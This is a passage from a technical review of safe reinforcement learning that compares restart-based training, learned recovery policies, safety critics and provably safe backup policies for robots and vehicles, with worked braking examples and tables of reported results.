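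More test episodes would reduce this error but not the variation between training runs. Sauer's results illustrate that variation. In the *Point* robot's level 1 *Goal* task, plain PPO and a version with a safety constraint were about equally unsafe on average over five runs, but when Sauer tested only the best run of each, PPO was clearly less safe. Scherer's *Goal* results come from one run per setting, so they cannot show which algorithm is usually safer, as Scherer acknowledges.

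### Weaknesses of the set-up

Several of the experiment's weaknesses would also arise on a grid, because they don't depend on continuous states or actions. One is the choice of policies to test. Scherer saved each policy every 50,000 steps and tested the saved version with the highest training reward. This is risky because training reward can be a poor guide to performance. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues measured policies separately throughout training on Racetrack and a grid task, and found that training reward could peak at a very different time from actual performance. In those cases, a policy chosen at the training peak was far from the best available.

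This choice may have put RARE at a disadvantage. PPO and SAC train on episodes that begin at the same place as the final test, but RARE also trains on episodes that begin from archived states, so its training reward could be high because those states were easy at the time. RARE already measures the policy from the real start every 50,000 steps, and Scherer could have used those measurements to choose RARE's checkpoint. A fair comparison would have needed the same tests for PPO and SAC.

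The evaluation stages also gave RARE more simulation than its baselines. Testing 26 states at least 10 times each takes at least 260 episodes, which in the *Goal* task can add up to 260,000 simulated steps for every 50,000 training steps. The agent does not learn directly from these steps, but PPO or SAC could have used the same computing time to train for longer.

Scherer's experiment also did not compare RARE with random restarts or Go-Explore. Müller had found on one Racetrack map that restarting from stored states mattered more than how the program chose them. The restarts alone, rather than the regret estimate, may therefore explain why RARE did better where it did in Scherer's experiment. Running RARE with equal priorities for all archived states would test this.

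Scherer also did not compare RARE with algorithms that learn from the safety cost. Sauer's experiments suggest that this would be a demanding test for RARE. In the *Point* robot's level 1 *Goal* task, plain PPO crashed in about half of its episodes late in training, despite tuned settings, ten million steps and fewer hazards. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost near a limit at every update, could hold the crash rate to 10%, although its return fell. With a limit of 39.4%, CPO crashed about 3,000 times during training, while PPO crashed about 6,600 times. Scherer used default settings and somewhat different tasks, so these figures do not show how CPO would have compared with RARE.

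### What continuity made harder

In a continuous space, RARE requires a rule for which states count as similar, and Scherer kept the original code's choice to compare only x and y. On a Racetrack map the walls stay in place, so states in the same cell differ mainly in speed. In the *Goal* task the objects also move between episodes, so at the same position the robot may have a clear path to the target in one episode and be surrounded by hazards in another.

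If the cell's best recorded value came from the easy layout, the difficult layout appears to have high regret even when the agent already handles it as well as possible. Random obstacles on a grid would cause the same error. Including the robot's speed and the distances to nearby objects in the comparison would help, but the *Car*, with its distance sensors, receives 72 numbers at each step of the *Goal* task, far too many for 25 stored states to cover.

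Because RAREID restores the layout, it keeps returning to the arrangements of objects in its archive, whereas PPO and SAC face a new arrangement in every episode. Repetition can help an agent learn a difficult manoeuvre, but it may also teach the agent to handle little beyond those layouts. Scherer's experiment does not separate these effects. One could test for them by keeping the robot's position and speed but moving the objects, although the agent would then no longer start from the state whose regret was measured.

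RARE needs the value of each state to select states for its archive, and continuous actions made this value harder to get from SAC. PPO has a network that predicts it, but this version of SAC predicts only the value of a state and an action together. Deep Q-learning uses the highest value among the listed actions as the value of the state. SAC has no such list, so Scherer used the value of the policy's most likely action. That would be exact if the policy always took that action, but SAC chooses its actions partly at random. The program should therefore average over the possible actions and include the bonus for variety. It could approximate this average by sampling several actions.

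Scherer suggests that this approximation may explain why some SAC versions of RARE did worse than plain SAC. It can explain only part of the problem, because RAREID-PPO did not need the approximation and also fell behind its baseline with the *Point* robot on level 2. The approximate values affect which states enter the archive, while the regret estimates come from simulated episodes.

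## Learned recovery policies for machines that cannot be reset

A simulator can restore a saved state, but a physical robot that falls over or pushes an object out of reach has to undo the mistake itself or wait for a person. Two kinds of learned policy can partly replace the restore function. A goal-conditioned policy takes a target state as an extra input and drives the machine there, so that it can practise from a stored state. A recovery policy only has to steer the machine out of danger, to any safe state. The methods below use such policies mainly to reduce harm during training, though some keep them active afterwards.

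### Arriving near a stored state

A simulator restores a stored state exactly, but a moving machine always misses by a little. Suppose a car tries to return to a stored position 20 m from a wall, and its stopping position follows a bell curve centred on that target with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The probability of stopping within r metres of the target is the area under the curve over that interval, which shrinks to zero as r does. The car therefore has zero probability of stopping at exactly 20 m, and a policy rewarded only for exact arrival would never receive a reward.

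The designer has to accept a tolerance region instead. The car stops within 0.1 m of the target 68% of the time. If six independent readings must each be within one standard deviation, the success rate falls to 10%. Allowing two standard deviations raises it to 76%. A wider region is easier to reach, but the car may arrive in a state that differs more from the stored one. With a tolerance of 0.2 m/s, a car returning to 9 m and 5.9 m/s could arrive at 6.1 m/s, too fast to stop. RARE's regret estimate for the stored state would then be wrong for the state the car practises from.

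Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, use a tolerance region for the simplest case, where the target is always the start of the task. In their locomotion and pushing tasks, a reset counts as successful when a score of how closely the state resembles the starting conditions exceeds 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They point out that a simulator can compute this score directly, while a real robot has to judge from noisy sensors whether it has arrived. Lee extends the approach to varied starting and goal states, and chooses practice states that are neither too hard nor too easy for the agent at its current stage.

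### From unfamiliar states to irreversible ones

PI-SRL, an early recovery method for continuous states and actions, switches to a fallback whenever the agent is in an unfamiliar state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first published in 2012) assumes that the designers already have a safe but mediocre controller, called the baseline behaviour. The agent stores cases, each consisting of a state, an action and a value. A state is "known" if it lies within a distance θ of a stored case, and the agent then takes that case's action. Otherwise, the baseline behaviour takes over until the agent is back in a known state.

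The agent begins by copying the baseline. In a helicopter-hovering task, a copy made only by recording the baseline's actions kept crashing, even with 600,000 stored cases. Small differences between its actions and the baseline's added up and carried it to states with no stored case nearby. PI-SRL therefore lets the copy act and adds a case whenever the baseline has to step in. It then adds random noise to the copied actions to look for better ones, and keeps changes only from episodes whose reward is close to the best so far. The agent needs some noise to learn anything new, but the risk depends on how much is added, because with a lot of noise the agent often leaves the known region.

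A familiar state is not necessarily safe, because a doomed state can lie within θ of a safe stored case. The baseline also takes over only after the agent has entered an unknown state, which may be too late.

*Leave no Trace* checks each action before the agent takes it. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return to the start. The reset policy's network estimates the value Q_reset(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then trying to return. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back. When the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the agent takes the action, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent is reset manually.

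In a simulated task in which an arm pushes a puck, this method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A two-legged robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training, and it earned a higher reward because it spent less time stuck after falling off. Raising the abort threshold in the pushing task cut manual resets by another 33% while barely reducing the reward. Each result is the median of the training runs, out of five, that solved the task. Eysenbach and colleagues report that all runs succeeded in most experiments, so leaving out failed runs probably matters less here than in the RARE experiments.

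Like RARE, the method can also change where practice begins, and it does so without restoring a simulator. In one task, the reset policy learns to insert a peg into a hole while the forward policy learns to pull it out. Early aborts keep the peg close to the hole at first, then let it move farther away as the reset policy improves. An agent that always started with the peg outside never learned to insert it.

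### Recovery RL and its short warning

An agent often does not need to return to its starting state. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) consider full resets impractical or inefficient in many cases, so in *Recovery RL* the agent retreats only to a nearby safe state. A task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety. A safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation, checks each action the task policy proposes. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead.

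The critic learns a discounted probability of violation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c(s) is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A violation that is certain to happen k steps ahead has a risk of γ_risk^k. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. A crash that is certain to happen five steps ahead then has a risk of 0.33, which triggers the recovery policy, but at six steps the risk is 0.26, which does not.

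This is a serious limitation for a machine with momentum. If the car makes ten decisions per second, the state at 9 m and 7 m/s, where a crash is already unavoidable, is 17 steps from impact even under full braking, and its risk is only 0.02. The recovery policy would not take over until about half a second before the crash. With the settings Thananjeyan and colleagues used across their tasks, the critic detects an inevitable violation only two to eight steps ahead. That can be enough for a slow robot that stops almost at once. A larger γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but they found that too large a value makes the critic assign high risk to so much of the space that it no longer separates safe from unsafe states.

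The task policy also needs to learn from steps on which the recovery policy overruled it. For these steps, Recovery RL records the task policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery policy's action, so the task policy is trained as if proposing a dangerous action leads to a retreat. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations during training, after adding 1 to both counts. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks. It scored about three times higher on a real surgical robot that had to steer its tip around obstacles using camera images, but each method had only three runs on the robot.

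The remaining violations had different causes. When the simulated robot had to lift a block without toppling others, the recovery policy was already active in over 95% of violations, so the warning came too late or the recovery was too weak. On the real surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active during a violation, because the critic had not detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could be used to call a human supervisor. That would help in the block task if the warning came early enough, but not on the surgical robot, where the critic gave no warning.

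### Whose risk should the critic measure?

Suppose the car is 9 m from the wall at 5 m/s and its task policy has not learned to brake. A critic that predicts outcomes under this policy rates the state as dangerous, although a competent driver could easily stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* therefore trains the critic to predict what happens if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. *Leave no Trace* had already used this approach to predict whether the agent could return to the start. The dead-ends paper describes Recovery RL's critic as scoring the task policy. Strictly, that critic scores the task and recovery policies combined, but it can still overestimate the risk when the task policy keeps steering the agent back into danger.

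If the recovery policy is optimal and the environment is deterministic, the critic's value is 0 in every recoverable state. The paper proves that a threshold of γ^H then keeps the agent out of all doomed states, provided each of them leads to a violation within H steps. At speeds of up to 10 m/s, the car can be doomed for up to five seconds, or 50 steps. With γ = 0.8, the threshold would be about 0.00001, which is far too small for a neural network to estimate reliably. With γ = 0.99, it would be about 0.6. A critic that scores a good recovery policy can use the larger γ because the value of recoverable states stays at 0.

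In four of five navigation tasks, the new method violated the constraint less often during training than Recovery RL did. With the *Point* robot, for example, it had 236 violations against 408. With a four-legged robot it had more, 706 against 546. Its largest advantage was in reward, which was 14.1 against 1.2 with the *Point* robot, because the agent could explore far more. The finished policy was safer than Recovery RL's in three of the five tasks.

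Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, also score the policy that takes over, and add a limit on the total risk. Their agent trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time. The backup policy minimizes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and a late violation counts as much as an early one. At step t, the agent may take action a only if

P(violation | take a now, then follow the backup policy) < ε_t.

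The states that meet this condition form the probabilistic safe set for that action. If the backup policy would crash from 9 m and 5 m/s in 20% of cases, no action there meets a 1% limit. Once the backup policy has learned to brake, gentle acceleration may meet the limit too. The set grows as the backup policy improves, up to the largest set possible under any policy.

The limits ε_t must add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole episode. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the chance of a violation then stays within ε if the backup policy's own risk from the starting state is below ε. These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose ε = 0.01 and an episode has two steps, each with a limit of 0.005. If every action in the starting state has a risk of 0.009, the backup policy acts and the agent incurs that risk. At the next step the task policy may take an action with a risk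 of 0.0049, which brings the total to almost 0.014. The conditions guarantee a risk of at most 2ε. To guarantee ε, the backup policy's initial risk plus all the step limits must total at most ε.

RECREG also replaces relabelling, which Goodall and Belardinelli say can leave the task policy stuck proposing unsafe actions with high expected rewards. Instead, it assigns a value of 0 to every rejected action. Since rewards in their analysis are never negative, no permitted action can have a lower value than a rejected one.

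The proofs apply to finite problems. When the agent has to learn the transition rule, it must try every state-action pair a number of times that grows with the number of states, which is impossible in a continuous space. The version for larger problems uses DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and simulates futures in it. Its safety depends on the accuracy of that model, so its backup policy is a recovery policy in the sense used here. Small risk limits are also hard to check by simulation. Limiting total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps means limiting it to 0.00001 per step, and confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 simulated futures without a violation for each decision. A designer can choose a looser limit, but Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee. In the video game Seaquest, RECREG earned more reward than two comparable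 methods and kept violations low.

### Learning from actions another policy chose

PPO estimates how to improve a policy from actions that the policy itself chose. It raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected and lowers the probability of the others. If a recovery policy takes over for part of an episode and PPO treats the recovery policy's actions as the learner's, PPO adjusts the learner for choices the learner never made. These changes also affect the learner's behaviour in safe states, because one network produces the actions for all states.

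The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each action by the ratio of the learner's probability of choosing it to the recovery policy's. Many recovery controllers always give the same command in the same state, so they have no probability density over continuous actions and the ratio is undefined.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the ratio. Their designers specify a safe region R around a robot's upright posture. The learner, π_θ, acts inside R, and a fixed recovery policy acts outside it. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the learner's action probabilities inside R, the recovery policy's outside R, and the probabilities of the resulting movements. Only the learner's probabilities depend on its parameters θ, so the other factors disappear from the gradient of the logarithm:

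∇J_mix = E[(Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)) · G], with the sum over steps where sₜ is in R.

J_mix is the average return of the two policies working together. The return G includes rewards received during recovery, so a learner that keeps leaving the safe region and falling gets a lower return for the actions that took it there. The formula is unbiased for J_mix, but the learner's return without the recovery policy may differ. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if the learner alone would spend less than 1% of its discounted time outside R. They therefore keep the recovery policy active after training.

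If the recovery steps are left out, the learner also can't learn from them directly. SafeExplorer adds a term that trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from attempts that returned to the safe region. This region grows during training, so the learner gradually takes over more of the control.

The table shows the average number of falls in training over ten runs. HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant and Go1 have four legs. All three are simulated. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for falls and adjusts the penalty's weight.

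| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL's relabelling in PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer also earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with all three robots. The poor results for relabelling are not evidence against Recovery RL as published, because it learns with SAC, and Daneshmand and colleagues consider relabelling coherent for that kind of algorithm.

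Ant is the most informative case because its recovery policy often failed, bringing the robot back in only 70–91% of attempts, compared with 97–100% for the other two robots. With relabelling, the robot fell more often than under plain PPO, which had no recovery policy. SafeExplorer was the only method in the table to reach the chosen reward threshold, and it did so in all ten runs. Even with recovery switched off, the finished policy received about ten times as much reward as PPO's and fell about a tenth as often.

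The corrected gradient was not the main reason for this. Versions of SafeExplorer without selective imitation reached the threshold in at most two of ten runs. On HalfCheetah, the corrected gradient alone gave the lowest reward of any version tested. The correction removes an error, but the agent still needs another way to learn what to do at the edge of the safe region.

SafeExplorer reduced falls relative to PPO by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1, but these figures exclude falls that occurred while training the recovery policy. Including them lowers the factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8, which implies about 18,000 additional falls on Ant. The larger factors are a fair comparison if a suitable recovery policy already exists or many later training runs will share it. A poor recovery policy can be worse than having none, as in tests with another walking robot, where weak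 policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

### Learning danger from too few accidents

SafeExplorer needs a person to define the safe region, whereas Recovery RL's critic learns it. The main objection to safety critics is that they learn about danger from violations. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Where data are sparse, the critic has to extrapolate. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that learned safety filters can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe.

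If the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the agent may take it, suffer a violation and correct the estimate. When the critic learns only from the agent's own experience, the opposite error goes uncorrected because the agent never takes an action rated as dangerous. The first kind of error tends to cause accidents, while the second tends to reduce performance.

One approach is to collect violations beforehand, under controlled conditions. Recovery RL did much worse without such data, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough in the block-lifting task. For the surgical robot, a simple hand-written policy steered the tip towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations, which the reported violation counts leave out. The dead-end method used 2 million steps. Half came from an ordinary SAC training run and half from random actions, which were added because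 the failures in the SAC data were too similar to one another. The method kept only the last 100 steps before each violation, so if the 2 million steps are those it kept, they contain at least 20,000 violations. Prior data help most when the accidents happen in a simulator or on a cheap machine.

Another approach is to make the critic pessimistic about untried actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to raise its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lower them for actions in the recorded data. This is meant to overestimate the probability of failure wherever the policy departs from what the agent has tried. The paper derives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training. However, if the critic rates nearly everything as dangerous, its estimates no longer indicate which changes to the policy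 would make it safer.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism mainly where the critic is uncertain. Its Uncertain Safety Critic estimates how strongly each example would change the network and increases the penalty where the effect is strong, since a strong effect is treated as a sign of uncertainty. The penalty doubles if the predicted cost is above average. The critic also fills gaps by interpolating from nearby examples that it predicts with confidence.

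Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, citing a task in which the *Car* robot presses buttons. The average cost in that task was 6.01 with their new critic and 9.50 with an algorithm that ignores safety, a reduction of 37%. In a harder version, the same comparison shows a 39% reduction, from 10.30 to 6.32. In the easier version, an ordinary safety critic had a cost of 5.96 and the conservative one 5.57, both slightly lower than the new critic's. Over all six tasks, the new critic had a lower cost than the ordinary one in three and a higher cost in three, but it earned more reward in five. Its advantage over an ordinary critic is therefore better performance at similar safety. The experiments did not include a recovery policy.

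An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to switch policies. Eysenbach and colleagues train 20 copies of the reset policy's critic and abort the attempt if any copy predicts that the reset will fail. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adjusts the switching rule based on the filter's past errors, so some errors must occur before the rule can adapt.

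Switching early helps only if the recovery policy can recover from the state in which it takes over. Recovery RL trains its critic and its recovery policy on the same data, so where the critic is uncertain because it has few examples, the recovery policy has had little training too. PI-SRL's baseline controller does not depend on the agent's data in this way, but its designers need some other reason to trust it in states the agent has never visited.

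## Backup policies with safety proofs

An agent with a backup policy can remain provably safe while exploring outside the set of states where that policy is known to be safe. The proof holds whatever actions the learner proposes, so the learner can be an untrained neural network.

### The argument, and a car with uncertain brakes

The argument has three premises:

1. The machine starts in a known set of states, S₀, and the backup policy keeps it safely in that set forever.
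2. A model predicts a range of outcomes for each action, and the true outcome always lies in that range.
3. Before each exploratory action, the agent checks that the backup would still work afterwards. For every outcome in the range, the backup must bring the machine back to S₀ without passing through an unsafe state. If the check fails, the agent follows the backup instead.

Safety follows by induction. The backup works at the start because the machine is in S₀. Suppose it works at some step. If the agent explores, the check has already shown that the backup will work at the next step. If the agent follows the backup, it continues a manoeuvre that was already going to succeed. Either way, the backup still works one step later, so the machine never enters an unsafe state.

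For the car driving towards a wall, S₀ contains the states in which the car has stopped before the wall, and the backup is full braking. As before, b is 2 m/s², but the agent knows only that it is at least 1.5 m/s², so the backup passes the check if v² ≤ 3D after the action. The agent chooses an action ten times per second.

| State now | Proposed action | State after 0.1 s | v² | 3D | Decision |
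|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m, 5 m/s | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 8.49 m, 5.2 m/s | 27.0 | 25.5 | brake instead |
| 9 m, 5 m/s | coast | 8.5 m, 5 m/s | 25.0 | 25.5 | coast |
| 8.5 m, 5 m/s | coast | 8 m, 5 m/s | 25.0 | 24.0 | brake instead |

With the true brakes, all three proposals would have been safe. Uncertainty about the brakes restricts the agent, but it can loosen this restriction by measuring how quickly it slows down. When it brakes from 5 m/s, its speed falls to 4.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, compared with 4.85 m/s in the worst case. If its sensors are accurate enough to show that the brakes deliver at least 1.9 m/s², the highest speed it can justify at 9 m rises from 5.2 to 5.8 m/s.

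### Planning with a way back

Koller and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm called SafeMPC. It uses model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new state. SafeMPC accepts only plans that end in S₀.

Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, SafeMPC uses a Gaussian process to correct a rough physical model. From the current state, it computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state with high probability, then a second ellipsoid around every state the machine could reach from the first, and so on to the end of the plan. Every ellipsoid must lie within the safety limits, and the last must lie inside S₀. If the planner finds no acceptable plan at the next step, the machine carries out the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup, so the guarantee does not require the planner to succeed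 every time.

The ellipsoids grow quickly if the plan is a fixed list of actions, because nothing corrects small deviations. Koller and colleagues also plan a correction for each step, which pulls the predicted states back towards the centre of the ellipsoid.

They tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, with plans of one to five steps. With one-step plans, the agent could go only one step outside S₀, so it soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside S₀, and the agent became too cautious. Adding a second, more ambitious plan with the same first action as the return plan let the agent gather more information at every planning length except one step. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they replaced the theoretical width of the confidence intervals with a fixed factor of 2, so the experiment tests the mechanism without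 the full guarantee.

### Comparing risks instead of checking a path

An agent may have no model that can enclose its future states in ellipsoids. SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, needs only an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted probability of failure after taking action a in state s and then following the backup μ. The backup takes over if

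Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where Q(s, μ) is the risk if the backup also chooses the first action. The learner's action may thus add at most η to the risk. Where the backup would fail whatever the agent did first, the difference is close to zero and the learner keeps control. A fixed limit on Q would hand such states to a backup that can't help.

The paper proves that the discounted probability of failure during training is at most

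Q(start, μ) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ),

where σ limits how much the estimate can understate the risk in a single step. Suppose the backup has a 1% risk from the start, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001. With σ = 0, the bound is 2%. With σ = 0.001, it is 12%. Small errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee gradually, but the factor of 100 makes them expensive.

SAILR also avoids the problem that PPO has with actions chosen by another policy. In the learner's training data, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1, so the backup's later actions are never included. The learner comes to avoid interventions, and the trained policy can then run without the backup. The trained policy's risk exceeds the training bound by at most ε, the gap between its return and the best possible return in this altered task.

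Safety interventions can lower the return if the best policy would itself trigger them. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the return can fall short of the best policy's by up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the discounted probability that the best policy triggers an intervention. For P = 5% and γ = 0.99, the first term is 10, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

On a simulated half-cheetah that had to keep one body part within a range of heights, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than constrained methods such as CPO. A simple rule based only on the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. According to the paper, this was probably because the rule sometimes rejected every available action. A learner can then collect rewards on the way to a state where this happens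 and accept the penalty at the end. Comparing each action with the backup policy avoids this, because the action with the lowest estimated risk always passes. The versions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe after training.

The experiments also used a cost that rises as the robot approaches the limit, so the backup policy intervenes earlier. This extra margin partly explains the low number of violations.

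### Where the first backup comes from

Unlike a parked car, an aircraft in flight has no obvious backup. MASE, the method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's actions include an emergency stop. When the agent can't certify any ordinary action as safe, it executes the stop and receives a large penalty for the action that led to that state, so over time it learns to avoid such states. If its safety estimates are too cautious, it stops and is penalized even when safe actions remain.

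Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, lists a privileged "emergency reset" button among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier work. The assumption is unrealistic for machines with momentum. A car's only emergency stop is full braking, which fails at a distance of 9 m and a speed of 7 m/s, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. The assumption is reasonable for a slow robot arm or a process that a person can interrupt at any time.

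The other methods need a controller and a set in which it works, and in their experiments both came from knowledge that a real learner might lack. Koller and colleagues designed their backup controller from a physical model with the wrong mass and no friction, but they took S₀ from within the region where that controller actually stabilizes the pendulum, and finding that region requires the true dynamics. In Goodall's hardest task, the linear backup came from measuring how the simulator responds to small changes around a standing posture, so the designers used the dynamics even though the agent did not know them. On a physical machine, engineers would have to obtain this first set from a trusted model or careful tests. Wendl and colleagues instead start from a cautious policy prepared with recorded data or a simulator.

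SAILR makes a weaker assumption, since its backup policy has to be safe only from the starting states. Someone still has to know how risky the policy is from those states.

### When the model is wrong

The induction can fail if the true outcome falls outside the predicted range even once. Suppose the agent assumes a braking deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and drives at 5.2 m/s, the certified limit at 9 m from the wall. On a wet patch where the brakes deliver only 1.2 m/s², the car needs 11.25 m to stop and hits the wall at 2.3 m/s, even though every earlier check would have passed.

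Safety proofs based on Gaussian processes guard against this by assuming a limit on how complicated the model's error can be. The designers have to supply that limit, and data from dry roads can't confirm that it holds on ice.

Goodall's shield shows how the assumption works in practice. It fits one Gaussian process to each state variable. Before each action, it predicts the result of that action followed by N steps of a linear backup policy, again as a series of ellipsoids. The learner may act if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last lies inside S₀. Otherwise the backup acts. As in RECREG, each check allows a small risk, and these risks add up. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the agent is guaranteed to stay safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 90%.

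Because the backup is linear, a program can compute the ellipsoids with formulas. This avoids the hundreds of thousands of simulated runs per decision that RECREG would need to confirm a risk of 0.00001.

At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of ten tasks. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest return in seven tasks, counting two ties. Its closest rivals, two versions of model predictive shielding, had the advantage of exact, noise-free dynamics. Early in training, however, the shielded agent did violate the limits because the Gaussian processes were not yet calibrated, and the theorem applies only once they are. The pseudo-code also starts with random experience collected without the shield. This early period is the most dangerous for an agent learning on a physical machine. Koller and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their first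 25 measurements inside S₀ with the backup in control.

The published guarantee is also somewhat too strong. Goodall sets the width of the ellipsoids using the one-dimensional normal distribution. At a tolerance of 0.00001, a four-dimensional state falls outside such an ellipsoid about 0.11% of the time, over 100 times as often as intended. The test is correct for a single linear limit at a single step, because crossing that limit depends on only one combination of the state variables. But the proof requires every limit to hold at all N predicted steps. Making the ellipsoids about 25% wider would correct the error for four dimensions, and dividing the tolerance among the N steps would account for the repeated checks.

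### When the backup is weak

The agent can explore only where its backup policy works, which may be a small part of the recoverable states. If the backup brakes at 0.75 m/s², the limit becomes v² ≤ 1.5D. At 9 m, the car can then drive no faster than 3.7 m/s, although full braking could stop it from 6 m/s.

Goodall's experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is an extreme case because the shield intervened at every step and the learner never controlled the robot. Hopper's state has 11 numbers, and the linear backup can only hold it upright in a small region around one posture. The robot stood still for all 1,000 steps and collected the full reward of 1,000 for not falling, which appears in the results table as perfect safety and one of the highest returns.

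The rule for switching to the backup also affects how much the agent can do. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three rules that use the same backup:

- Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup would work after one more short interval of the task controller.
- Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the task controller can run before a safe switch.
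- A backup control barrier function changes the controller's command just enough to keep the machine where the backup would work immediately.

In one test, a robot must travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the corridor moves through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drives the robot into a pocket in the side wall. The other test is set on a highway with a moving vehicle in the next lane. The percentages are the share of steps on which each rule left the task controller's command unchanged.

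| Rule | Hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

Near the end of the hallway, a robot that turned back to the pocket would meet the obstacle, but if it kept going it would reach the goal and be safe there. Model predictive shielding rejects the move because it considers only the early switch to the backup policy. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, as long as gatekeeper's search includes that early switch.

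The size of the gain is less certain, since each figure averages five simulated trials. The comparison also assumes a known, deterministic model, and an agent still learning its dynamics would probably gain less. Gatekeeper looked ahead by up to ten seconds in the hallway, and a learned model's uncertainty would grow over that time, as it did in Koller and colleagues' five-step plans.

A better backup policy enlarges the safe region. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train one with reinforcement learning. A simple controller provably keeps the machine in a small set around an equilibrium, and a neural network learns to bring the machine into that set from elsewhere. The network's value is βᴺ if the machine arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it fails, with β slightly below 1, so training favours reaching the set quickly and safely.

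Because the dynamics are known and deterministic, one simulated run from the current state shows whether the backup succeeds from there, without a general proof about the network. A policy that would otherwise be a recovery policy therefore counts as a backup policy in each state from which the simulated run succeeds.

Yun and colleagues compared the resulting region with a numerical approximation of the largest possible one, using a simple lane-keeping vehicle whose state consists of sideways position, speed and heading. On a 256-by-241 grid of positions and headings at a single speed of 5 m/s, a learned backup with three seconds to return covered 98.18% of the points that the approximation marked as safe. The backup used in the driving task was trained separately and had one second to return. It could recover from 33% of all the states tested, compared with 23% for a linear controller.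 The uncovered points restrict the agent somewhat but do not make it less safe, because it checks its actual state as it drives.

The largest test system was a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. It had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. A grid is impractical in ten dimensions, so states relevant to the task were sampled instead. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of these states, and a hand-designed one from 60%. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. With the learned backup, the quadrotor's typical position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m, and neither version crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test episodes.

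With an exact model, a longer return time can enlarge the region and never shrinks it, but it takes more computing. The method's main limitation is that it needs an exact model, since the proof does not cover uncertain dynamics. Yun and colleagues also have not tested it on hardware. Implementation can matter even when the model is exact. Model predictive shielding also has a safety proof, but in their lane-keeping task it broke the limits in 2.2% of episodes, apparently because it switched rapidly back and forth near the boundary.

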